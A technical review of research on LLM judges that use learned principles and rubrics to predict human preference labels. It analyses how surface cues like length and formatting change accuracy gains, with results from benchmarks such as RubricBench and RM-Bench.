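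In practice, a judge rarely relies on the list alone. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method further with six models on held-out pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries compared chatbot answers. The study used longer lists of 30 principles, but many hardly ever applied. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, the median principle was relevant to 3.8% of the training pairs.

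Judges using these lists correctly predicted 64.5% of the held-out labels. When Clifford and colleagues replaced the judge's verdict with a majority vote of the applicable principles, accuracy fell to 60.7%. They conclude that the judge fills gaps in the list with its own background preferences, so some of the accuracy comes from the judge, not the principles. After they refined the principles to apply more widely, the vote reached 64.6% and the judge 65.5%, which leaves much less for background preferences to explain. The comparison didn't include a judge without principles, so it can't show whether the original or refined principles improved accuracy.

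DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini learned quite different principles from the PRISM dataset, yet each model, judging with its own list, predicted about 66% of the held-out labels. GPT-4o-mini's first ten principles included preferences for practical cashflow advice and for more detailed cleaning steps. Such principles rarely apply to conversations about politics or religion, so the model probably based most of those verdicts on its existing preferences or on broader principles in the list.

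### Flipped labels compared with real disagreement

The flipped-label experiment shows that a judge can use learned principles, so an inability to use them doesn't explain the small gains on ordinary datasets. GPT-4o learned from 65 pairs to predict choices that ran against its training, and the result carried over to new pairs. Fine-tuning on the same data was much less effective. PairRM, a small model trained to score answers, improved only from 35.4% to 38.5% agreement with the flipped labels, and from 37.4% to 50.0% in the larger run.

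But flipping every label creates an unusually simple kind of disagreement, because a judge could predict the new labels by reversing its usual choices, without understanding any principle. Findeis and colleagues included this baseline, and it scored 72.3%, about 6 points more than GPT-4o with the learned principles. In the larger run, reversing GPT-4o's unaided verdicts would give 66.2%, compared with 61.5% with principles.

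The size of the gain is also consistent with GPT-4o having done roughly that. If a judge with accuracy *a* reverses a random share *s* of its verdicts, its new accuracy is *a* + *s*(1 − 2*a*). To rise from 26.9% to 66.4%, it would need to reverse 86% of them, and the figure for the larger run is 85%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may elicit an "opposite persona", which also decides pairs that no principle covers. They offer this to explain why leaving duplicate principles in the list improved GPT-4o's accuracy on flipped labels, but they did not test it directly.

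Real labels rarely differ from a judge's verdicts as completely as flipped labels. In the PReMISE comparison, every judge given the direct prompt without principles matched more than half the labels on every dataset. To help on such a dataset, a principle must change the judge's verdicts on the pairs where people choose differently and leave its other verdicts unchanged. The gain from flipped labels doesn't show how well judges can make such selective changes. Low accuracy without principles doesn't guarantee room for improvement either, since the annotators may disagree with one another.

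Findeis and colleagues found a more realistic kind of disagreement in HH-RLHF by treating its two parts separately. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in one part and the less harmful answer in the other, where the prompts were meant to elicit harmful content. GPT-4o-mini learned separate principles from 100 pairs of each part, and with them it outperformed the unaided judge on 1,000 new pairs from the same part. The principles for one part did not transfer well to the other.

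These two aims can conflict, since a harmless answer to a dangerous request may have to be unhelpful. Without principles, a judge prompted to pick the "best" answer has no information about which aim the annotators had. The learned principles supply it. Similarly, Murugadoss and colleagues found that naming the quality to be scored helped GPT-4 Turbo more than explaining it did. The conflict between aims may also explain why Roy and colleagues found smaller gains on HH-RLHF, where each rubric had to cover the whole dataset.

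### Principles for groups and individuals

Principles should help more with people whose preferences differ from the average, because a judge trained on typical choices will predict theirs less well. Findeis and colleagues tested this with two groups of PRISM participants, each born in a different region, and with two Chatbot Arena users selected for their differing preferences. GPT-4o judged each set of pairs without principles, with principles learned from that set, and with principles learned from the other group or user.

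| Labels from | Pairs | Unaided accuracy (%) | Own principles (%) | Other's principles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM group A | 30 | 58.3 | 77.2 | 50.0 |
| PRISM group B | 80 | 57.1 | 61.5 | 37.9 |
| Arena user A | 12 | 83.3 | 93.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena user B | 9 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 79.6 |

All four gains are in-sample because the sets were too small to hold any pairs back. The improvement is about one pair for user A and an average of half a pair for user B.

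The choice of PRISM pairs also made the groups easier to predict. Group A's set contains only pairs in which its members preferred an answer from Mistral-7B, and group B's set contains only pairs in which its members rejected an answer from Llama-2-7B. A principle could therefore score well by describing one model's style. Group A's principles strongly favoured concise answers, which may reflect Mistral-7B's style more than what people from that region generally prefer.

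Written descriptions of users have helped much less consistently on held-out pairs. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had a model write a persona from each user's past choices, a short description of the user's likely interests and preferences. They tested judges on other pairs from the same users, giving them the persona, a selection of the past choices, or both. For PRISM, they also tried giving the judge the user's demographic details.

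| Information about the user | Arena, 8B judge (%) | Arena, 70B judge (%) | PRISM, 8B judge (%) | PRISM, 70B judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Demographic details | – | – | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Persona | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Past choices | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Persona and past choices | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |

The judges are Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The margins of error are about 4 points for Arena and 1.2 for PRISM. Neither the persona nor the demographic details improved the 70B judge's accuracy, while past choices added 5.3 points on Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. The persona helped the 8B judge somewhat, and the gain reached 5.5 points on Arena and 2.2 on PRISM when Ryan and colleagues wrote the persona with instructions optimised on the 70B model.

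Prior agreement can't explain why the persona failed to help the larger judge. Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed, which removed most of the cases that shared preferences could settle. Unaided accuracy on the remaining pairs was close to 50%, so the judge had little useful knowledge for a persona to displace. The difficulty seems to be inferring a particular person's preferences from few examples, with a median of 7 pairs per user on Arena and 22 on PRISM. Past choices may work better than a persona because they preserve details that the persona loses or misinterprets. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) also predicts each evaluator's judgements from that person's earlier ones rather than from written principles.

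Better information about the user can produce a much larger gain. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover the points and another to avoid them. Without information about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash picked the answer written to cover the points in 65% to 76% of pairs, depending on the model and topic, but with the user's actual list they picked it almost every time.

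That result is partly circular because the list determined which answer counted as preferred. It shows that judges can use accurate personal criteria, but no user chose between the answers. Ma and colleagues attribute the unaided judges' success to overlap between personal wishes and general preferences. The intended answers were also somewhat better in general. Human raters scored them 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the topic, and scored the others 4.30 to 4.55.

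In real use, the judge would have to infer the list. When Ma and colleagues put the user's past questions directly into the prompt, accuracy fell below the unaided level. When they instead used a separate model, trained on about 24,000 questions with known lists, to turn the same history into criteria for the new question, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the unaided level. This gain comes from criteria written without access to the test lists, but it depends on far more training data than a few choices by one person would provide.

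Evaluations of personalised answers can also reward general appeal rather than knowledge of the user. In *APM* (2026), the judge gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores to answers from a model told to write as if it knew the user well, even though it had no information about them. *APM* corrects for this by simulating a user who is equally likely to want each principle followed or opposed. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 on each principle separately, and a score of *s* becomes 11 − *s* if the user wants that principle opposed. An answer written without knowledge of the user therefore has an expected score of 5.5, however much the judge likes it.

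## How surface cues in the labels change the sign of the gain

A surface cue is a feature of an answer, such as length, formatting or a confident tone, that a reader can notice without checking whether the answer is good. Annotators' choices often follow such cues, but the direction varies between datasets. If annotators usually chose the longer answer, a rubric that makes the judge favour detail will raise its accuracy, and one that makes it focus on content may lower it. If they usually chose the shorter answer, the effects reverse. The same rubric can therefore raise a judge's accuracy on one dataset and lower it on another, even when the judge applies it the same way to both.

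### Cues in three sets of human labels

Findeis and colleagues searched for cues by having GPT-4o-mini generate 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs. They hand-picked the principles that suggested an undesirable bias and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. For each pair, GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that better fitted the principle or marked the principle as irrelevant.

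The first figure in each table entry is the share of relevant pairs on which the principle matches the label, so 50% means the cue does not predict the label. The figure in brackets is the share of all pairs to which the principle is relevant.

| Choose the answer that … | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| is too long | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| is more concise and better structured | 42.9% (95.5%) | 42.7% (94.6%) | 47.4% (98.6%) |
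| repeats itself | 39.7% (12.8%) | 35.1% (3.0%) | 44.7% (7.3%) |
| has a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| sounds more casual and friendly | 43.3% (61.2%) | 41.1% (74.5%) | 43.8% (67.3%) |
| takes a firm position without nuance | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) | 58.6% (10.8%) |
| puts neutrality above information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |
| is too general and vague | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) | 30.4% (15.7%) |

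Length is a weak but clear cue in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. In AlpacaEval, its rate of 52.2% over about 520 relevant pairs can't be distinguished from chance. Numbered lists are a stronger cue in all three datasets, although the AlpacaEval figure comes from about 80 pairs and has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

PRISM participants tended to choose the more neutral answer, while Chatbot Arena users tended to reject it. Neutrality is relevant to nearly half of PRISM's pairs but only a tenth of Chatbot Arena's, probably because PRISM's conversations centre on values and controversial topics. A rubric that favours neutral answers would therefore tend to make the judge's predictions more accurate on PRISM and less accurate on Chatbot Arena.

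As the row on conciseness shows, "concise and well structured" favors the rejected answer in about 57% of the relevant pairs on Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Someone writing criteria without seeing the labels might include it because it sounds safe.

Findeis and colleagues caution that a principle can match the labels without having influenced the annotators. An annotator who picks the longer answer may do so because it answers more of the question. Cues also overlap, since answers with lists are often longer.

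In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) separated length from the other cues. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers. This kind of network breaks a text's numerical representation into a few recurring features. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in length stays the same.

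On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 points, so the preference for formatting is more than a preference for length. Informal language added 7 points on Reddit, but annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked it. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points on LMArena, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so their figures apply to the subjective part of each dataset.

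Their results also show that the wording of a learned principle matters. PRISM participants favoured a neutral, formal tone (9 points) and disliked answers that asserted definitive opinions (−8). They disliked answers that declined to express a personal opinion on controversial topics even more (−14). A judge told only to "prefer neutrality" might reward a neutral tone or a refusal to give an opinion.

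### How the same rubric can help and hurt

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a cue changes the sign of the gain. Let *c* now stand for the share of pairs in which the annotator preferred the longer answer. The unaided judge leans towards long answers, so it gets 80% of those pairs right but only 40% of the rest. Its accuracy is

0.80*c* + 0.40(1 − *c*) = 0.40 + 0.40*c*

Now give the judge task-derived criteria, which someone wrote from the prompt without seeing any labels. They direct the judge to check what the answers contain, and it pays less attention to length. It gets 72% right where the annotator preferred the longer answer and 60% right elsewhere. Its accuracy is 0.60 + 0.12*c*, so

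gain from task-derived criteria = 0.20 − 0.28*c*

Alternatively, give the judge a learned principle: "choose the more detailed answer". The judge now leans towards length even more, and gets 88% and 30% right. Its accuracy is 0.30 + 0.58*c*, so

gain from the learned principle = 0.18*c* − 0.10

| Longer answer preferred (*c*) | Unaided accuracy (%) | With task-derived criteria (%) | With learned principle (%) | Gain, task-derived | Gain, learned |
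|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | +20.0 | −10.0 |
| 50% | 60.0 | 66.0 | 59.0 | +6.0 | −1.0 |
| 60% | 64.0 | 67.2 | 64.8 | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| 70% | 68.0 | 68.4 | 70.6 | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| 85% | 74.0 | 70.2 | 79.3 | −3.8 | +5.3 |

The task-derived criteria stop helping when *c* passes about 71%, and the learned principle starts helping at about 56%. The judge behaves the same way in every row, and only the mix of pairs changes.

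More generally, let *c* be the share of pairs where the cue points to the labelled answer, *g*₁ the gain on those pairs, and *g*₂ the gain on the rest. The overall gain is *c* × *g*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *g*₂. Its sign depends on *c* only if the rubric helps on one group of pairs and hurts on the other. If a study reported *g*₁ and *g*₂, readers could estimate the gain for any other value of *c*, as long as the pairs were otherwise similar.

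Real length cues are much weaker than the 85% in the last row. If *c* took the three datasets' values of 52% to 58%, the task-derived criteria in this example would gain 4 to 5 points, while the learned principle would change accuracy by only −0.6 to +0.4 points because length barely predicts the labels. Numbered lists predict the labels better, but the list principle is relevant to only 12% of AlpacaEval pairs. With the example's accuracies, a learned principle favouring lists would add about 0.4 points on AlpacaEval. Such weak or rarely relevant cues may be one reason why learned principles have made so little difference on general datasets.

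A learned principle can also describe a cue that predicts the labels poorly. In three of their six runs on the original AlpacaEval labels, Findeis and colleagues obtained a list with a principle favouring verbose or redundant answers. If GPT-4o chose between two answers by that principle alone, it would probably be right only about half the time, well below its accuracy without principles. This could explain some of the accuracy it lost with learned principles, if that loss was more than noise.

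Two unaided judges matched only 38.8% and 40.2% of the labels on *RubricBench*, fewer than they would by guessing. This suggests that whatever features they relied on mostly pointed to the rejected answer.

### Predicting annotators and judging quality

In the bottom row of the example, the judge with the learned principle matches 79.3% of the labels and the judge with task-derived criteria matches 70.2%, so the learned principle is clearly better for predicting what these annotators will choose next. Suppose the same two judges move to a second set of pairs, where experts have checked which answer is correct and the longer one is correct half the time. If the judges' accuracies on each kind of pair stay the same, the ranking reverses, and the judge with the learned principle picks the correct answer 59% of the time, compared with 66% for the judge with task-derived criteria.

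Users seem to give errors less weight than a strong judge does. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 5,200 Chatbot Arena pairs. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on properties such as politeness and the number of errors, and a regression estimated how much each property affected the choice. Between two answers that differed only in their number of severe errors, users would prefer the one with fewer 62.9% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 76.2%. For moderate errors, the figures were 52.5% and 58.0%. In casual conversation and questions of value, length increased an answer's appeal to users more than any other property did.

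The gap on errors may be smaller than it looks. GPT-4-Turbo both identified the errors and judged the pairs, so an error it overlooked would be missing from both steps. Four members of the research team checked the detected errors and agreed with 85% of them.

Li and colleagues also found that users disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. A customer support rubric might reasonably reward answers that acknowledge what the model can't confirm, because a confident invention could cost the customer money. When the labels come from users with this dislike, that criterion could lower the judge's accuracy while leading it to choose the more honest answer.

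Developers face the same conflict with refusals on LMArena. Movva and colleagues report that users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. A principle favouring answers that comply would probably raise the judge's accuracy on those votes. But when they relabelled the harmful examples, a model trained on the data scored 37% better on the safety part of RewardBench 2, with no loss in general performance. Higher accuracy on the original votes would therefore have been a reason to trust the judge less on safety.

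Criteria derived from the task can also reward surface cues. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer to a question is "Canberra", and the rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer that meets both style criteria scores two out of three, while a correct answer that meets neither scores one. Giving every criterion the same weight is enough to produce this result, even without biased labels.

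Yang and colleagues find such unnecessary criteria by having a model write the best answer it can that violates a criterion, then edit the answer to satisfy it. They drop the criterion if the edit doesn't improve the answer. In one of their examples, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning. The criterion fails the test because an answer can justify its choice just as well in one step, by pointing out that only 29 isn't divisible by 3.

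### When length and format are part of the quality

Preferring a long or formatted answer is not always a bias. A longer answer may cover a case that a shorter one omits, and a numbered list is easier to follow than a paragraph for someone assembling a shelf. A rubric that made the judge ignore length and formatting would then make it miss part of what makes an answer good.

The labels give this view some support. Chatbot Arena users and PRISM participants tended to prefer longer answers, but when one answer contained more redundant information, they chose the other 60% to 65% of the time. They also rejected the vaguer answer in nearly three-quarters of cases. This suggests they weren't simply rewarding word count, since padding should then have helped an answer.

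*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct test, changing one feature of an answer and leaving the rest alone. It covers length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a model rewrote answers to 100 questions to have more of the feature, then rewrote the results without it, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. Four reward models, which are trained to score answers, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the same pairs.

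The results for list formatting support the idea that format can affect preferences independently of content. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of cases and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so people mostly preferred the lists too, even though the content was meant to be the same. In a sample of these models' training data, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured.

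The other features give less support. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also differed widely from people on length and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage could be off by several points, but the gap on flattery is much larger, at 25 points or more.

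These findings suggest that different criteria will have different effects. Many judges favor flattery and vagueness more than people do, so a criterion that penalizes either should both raise accuracy on human labels and improve the judging. A criterion against lists would probably lower accuracy, and it isn't clear that it would improve anything. The effect of a length criterion is harder to predict because the answers in this experiment grew longer mainly through padding, whereas in ordinary datasets the longer answer often contains more information.

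Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with further training rather than a rubric, adding pairs in which the version with more of the feature was marked as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. A model's reliance on surface cues can evidently change considerably with little change in its overall benchmark score.

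### Varying style separately from correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that makes this reliance visible. It has a correct and an incorrect answer for each of about 1,300 prompts. In the chat section, GPT-4o wrote a good answer and then a version with a factual error. In the maths and coding sections, it attempted each problem several times, and automatic checks identified one right and one wrong attempt. The safety section pairs a refusal with an answer that complies, and the correct choice depends on whether the request is really harmful.

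GPT-4o also produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each style of the correct answer with each style of the incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three *Easy* pairs, the incorrect answer does in the three *Hard* pairs, and the styles match in the three *Normal* pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that uses length or Markdown as a sign of quality will do well on the Easy pairs and badly on the Hard ones. Always choosing the more elaborate answer would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard, an average of 50%, which is the same as guessing.

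The reward models of 2024 relied heavily on style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average, scored 89.0% on Easy pairs but 46.6% on Hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on Easy pairs and 69.4% on Hard ones. On a dataset containing only Easy and Hard pairs, Skywork would be more accurate if more than 42% of the pairs were Easy, and SOLAR would be more accurate below that. The mix of cues in a dataset can therefore change which of two judges is more accurate, just as it can change whether a rubric helps or hurts.

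The labels in RM-Bench record correctness, not people's choices. Some evidence links a reward model's score on the benchmark to the performance of models trained with it. Across models trained with different reward models, performance on maths, coding and safety tasks had a correlation of 0.55 with the reward model's RM-Bench accuracy, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But the RM-Bench correlation falls just short of conventional significance (*p* = 0.07).

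Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, tested rubrics on this benchmark. Their method trains a model to compare two answers and write a short rubric for that pair. They also trained a simpler version on rubrics that a larger model wrote in one step, without a detailed comparison. The table gives the accuracy of the judge, Qwen3-8B, on RM-Bench, RewardBench and RMB, another benchmark for reward models.

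| Rubric given to Qwen3-8B | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Written in one step | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| CDRRM | 90.4 | 86.1 | 80.8 |

The one-step rubrics added 6.3 points on RewardBench and 0.3 on RM-Bench. Style may explain part of the difference. Benchmarks built before RM-Bench often took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so criteria that describe a strong model's typical style could help there. They would not help on RM-Bench, where both answers come in every style. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject matter, so this explanation is a guess.

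CDRRM's rubrics raised the judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench by 11.4 points, from 74.7%. With them, the judge scored 90.4% on Easy pairs, 86.8% on Normal pairs and 81.1% on Hard pairs. The paper gives the unaided judge's accuracy only for the three kinds of pairs combined. If the unaided judge favoured elaborate answers at all, it scored at most 74.7% on Hard pairs and at least 74.7% on Easy pairs, so the rubrics added at least 6.4 points on Hard pairs and at most 15.7 points on Easy pairs.

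The gain was probably larger on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. With the rubrics, the judge's scores on Easy and Hard pairs differed by 9.3 points. Without them, the difference was probably larger, since it was more than 15 points for nine of the ten other models whose results the paper breaks down this way.

One of the paper's examples shows how a rubric can overcome a misleading style. The prompt requests an executive summary of a company's website. One answer is a complete sentence, and the other is a long report that has headings and numbered services but breaks off partway through a line. The unaided judge missed the abrupt ending and preferred the report, calling it comprehensive and well structured. The rubric's two rules prohibited stopping mid-sentence and including headings or bullet points that nobody requested. With those rules, the judge chose the short answer.

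The rule about completeness identifies a real fault, but the rule about headings and bullet points makes the judge count a surface cue against an answer instead of for it. That happens to suit this prompt, but rules like this could also raise accuracy on Hard pairs just by making the judge prefer plain answers, which would lower accuracy on Easy pairs. The 90.4% on Easy pairs suggests that CDRRM's rubrics mostly avoid this, but confirming it would require the unaided judge's score on the same pairs.

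These gains don't come from written principles alone. The rubric writer receives both answers, so it may have already identified the better one when it writes a rule against stopping mid-sentence. It also learned from rubrics written by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than the judge.

No study seems to have reported the gain from a rubric separately for pairs where a surface cue points to the labelled answer and pairs where it points away. RM-Bench already sorts its pairs this way, so running the unaided judge on the Easy and Hard pairs would be enough to measure the effect on correctness. For human preferences, researchers could sort an existing dataset by whether the annotator chose the longer answer and report *g*₁ and *g*₂. People would still need to check a sample of the pairs, because word counts can't show whether the extra length made the answer better.

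## Model-written and human-written criteria compared

Few of the rubrics in the PReMISE comparison, all written by language models, made a judge more accurate. *RubricBench*, a benchmark from March 2026, tests whether criteria written by people do better. On its pairs, seven judges averaged 83% accuracy with human-written criteria, 56% with criteria they wrote themselves, and 50% with none. But the researchers deliberately chose pairs that mislead judges, so gains this large are unlikely on ordinary data.

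### Selecting the pairs and writing the criteria

The pairs come from existing collections, including HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE, a benchmark with one part based on human preferences and another on correctness. The researchers kept 1,147 pairs that met at least one of three conditions. The first is that the prompt makes several demands, stated or implied. The second is that the rejected answer looks better than the preferred one because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident. The third is that evaluations written by several judge models contained at least two kinds of reasoning error, such as an invented step or a forgotten instruction.

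Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. A final list has 2 to 10 criteria, usually 4 to 6. Some cover needs that the prompt only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors. The annotators saw the prompt but not the two answers, so they couldn't tailor a criterion to a fault in either one.

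### Accuracy with each kind of rubric

The table gives each judge's accuracy, with its gain over the same judge without a rubric in brackets.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Self-generated rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 (+19.0) | 84.9 (+46.1) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 (+6.5) | 73.4 (+33.2) |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 (+3.1) | 82.9 (+31.4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 (+4.4) | 84.7 (+32.7) |
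| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 (+1.6) | 85.3 (+28.9) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 (+2.4) | 84.2 (+27.3) |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 (+3.1) | 82.5 (+25.2) |

Self-generated rubrics helped most where the judge did worse than chance without one. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from a baseline of 38.8%, but random guessing would have produced more than half of that gain by raising its accuracy to 50%. GPT-4o-mini stayed below 50% even with its own rubric. The other five judges gained 1.6 to 4.4 points. If a rubric changes 20% to 30% of the verdicts on 1,147 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points, so most of these five gains could be noise when taken individually.

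The results for DeepSeek-v3.2 vary greatly between kinds of task.

| Task | Share of pairs (%) | No rubric (%) | Self-generated rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 36.5 | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 |
| Coding | 23.9 | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 |
| Science and maths | 23.8 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 |
| Instruction following | 8.8 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 |
| Safety | 7.0 | 33.8 | 31.3 | 95.0 |

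About two-thirds of the gain from the self-generated rubric comes from chat, where the judge's accuracy rose from 26.5% unaided to 61.3% with the rubric. Reversing all the unaided verdicts would have scored higher still, at 73.5%. The unaided judge's prompt already included an instruction to ignore length, which evidently wasn't enough. The self-generated rubric didn't help on science, maths or safety.

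A small experiment suggests that the generated criteria are a bigger problem than the judge. Two people with experience of evaluating language models judged 100 of the pairs. They agreed with 92% of the labels when using the human rubrics, but only 61% when using rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini itself scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. The experiment didn't test people without a rubric, so it's unclear how much the human rubrics helped them. The gap between 83% and 92% suggests that LLM judges also make mistakes in applying good criteria.

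### What generated rubrics miss and what they add

The researchers compared the lists of criteria from five rubric-writing methods with the human-written lists. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same answers as a human-written one.

| Method | Criteria per prompt | Human criteria covered (%) | Generated criteria with no match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
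| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |

The generated lists miss between 46% and 74% of the human criteria, depending on the method. CheckEval misses the fewest, probably because it starts from broad criteria chosen by people. OpenRubric's lists are about three times as long as the human ones, but only about 4 of their 15 criteria match a human criterion. If a judge weights all criteria equally, the other 11 can easily outweigh those 4.

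*RubricBench* calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too strong. A criterion can be useful even if no annotator wrote it, and one that is somewhat broader than its human counterpart also counts as unmatched. A language model did the matching, and people agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria. Because roughly 7 in 10 generated criteria have no match, a matcher that labeled every criterion unmatched might have agreed with people nearly as often.

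In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 18% of the generated criteria as irrelevant to the prompt, compared with 10% of the human ones, and 13% as extremely rigid, compared with 8%. These differences seem too small to explain a 26-point gap in accuracy. The criteria missing from the generated lists probably matter more.

### Requests that a good answer shouldn't simply fulfil

One benchmark prompt asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". Answer A is a partial converter presented as complete. Answer B explains that full coverage isn't feasible and offers code for a limited set of queries.

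Under the human rubric, the answer must acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic, define which queries it supports and excludes, and implement the supported ones. B satisfies these three criteria, while A fails because it misleads the user about what the code can do.

The generated rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement. It also requires a specific software library and design pattern, neither of which the user requested. With this rubric, the judge accepts A for passing the implementation checks and rejects B for being incomplete. More careful judging wouldn't fix this, because B openly fails the completeness requirement. The rubric lacks the criterion about feasibility that the judge needs.

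The same thing happens with a vague question about the savings from "120000 for 30 year". Answer A asks for the missing interest rate, while answer B assumes 3% and calculates a total. The human rubric rewards asking for clarification, but the generated one checks the arithmetic, so A loses because it gives no number. In a third example, the user wants a graphic description of a celebrity's mutilated body. The human rubric requires a refusal, but the generated rubric checks for the requested details.

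In all three cases, the model turned the prompt's literal demands into a checklist, although a good answer would have questioned or refused them. This would explain why self-generated rubrics did so badly on safety, where Gemini-3-Flash scored 25.3% with its own rubric and 91.3% with the human one.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests for this kind of failure on a larger scale. It checks whether a generated rubric gives a higher score to an answer that breaks a limit set by the task's evidence than to an honest answer. This happened in 8% to 26% of 150 cases, depending on which of 11 generators wrote the rubric. It happened in none of 45 cases when the rubric respected those limits. But the rates depend heavily on how the researchers verify that an answer breaks a limit. Three verification methods applied to the same answers and scores gave rates from 33.3% to 75.6%.

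### Why more drafts and revisions don't help

Combining more generated rubrics did little to improve scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. One rubric from OpenRubric covers 47.5% of the human criteria, so four would together cover about 92% if their omissions were independent. So little improvement suggests that the rubrics share most of their omissions. If a model's first rubric has no criterion for whether a request is feasible, its thirty-second is likely to lack one too, and each rubric adds more irrelevant criteria.

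Adding more human-written criteria, by contrast, did help. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human list, 17 points more than with its own full rubric. It scored 85.3% with eight.

Asking the model to revise its rubric also made little difference. Over successive revisions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.4% and then 45.7%, and Gemini-3-Flash's went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then 58.2%. One reason may be that models are poor at recognising a bad criterion by reading it. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from the benchmark and asked models to pick the better version. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite picked the original only 36% of the time when it compared the rubrics themselves, but 77% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each rubric. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 72% and 84%. Revision may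 therefore work better if the model can see the kind of answer a criterion encourages.

### How far the human-rubric gains generalise

The choice of pairs in *RubricBench* inflates the gains over the unaided judge. The DeepSeek model tested on it scored 38.8%. An earlier version, DeepSeek-V3, matched 69.3% of the labels in the PReMISE study on HelpSteer3, one of the benchmark's sources. Suppose that one in ten pairs in an ordinary dataset resembles those in *RubricBench*, and that a human rubric adds 31 points on them, as it did for GPT-5.1. If the rubric has no effect on the other pairs, the overall gain is 3.1 points. If it lowers accuracy on them from 85% to 82%, the overall gain is 0.4 points.

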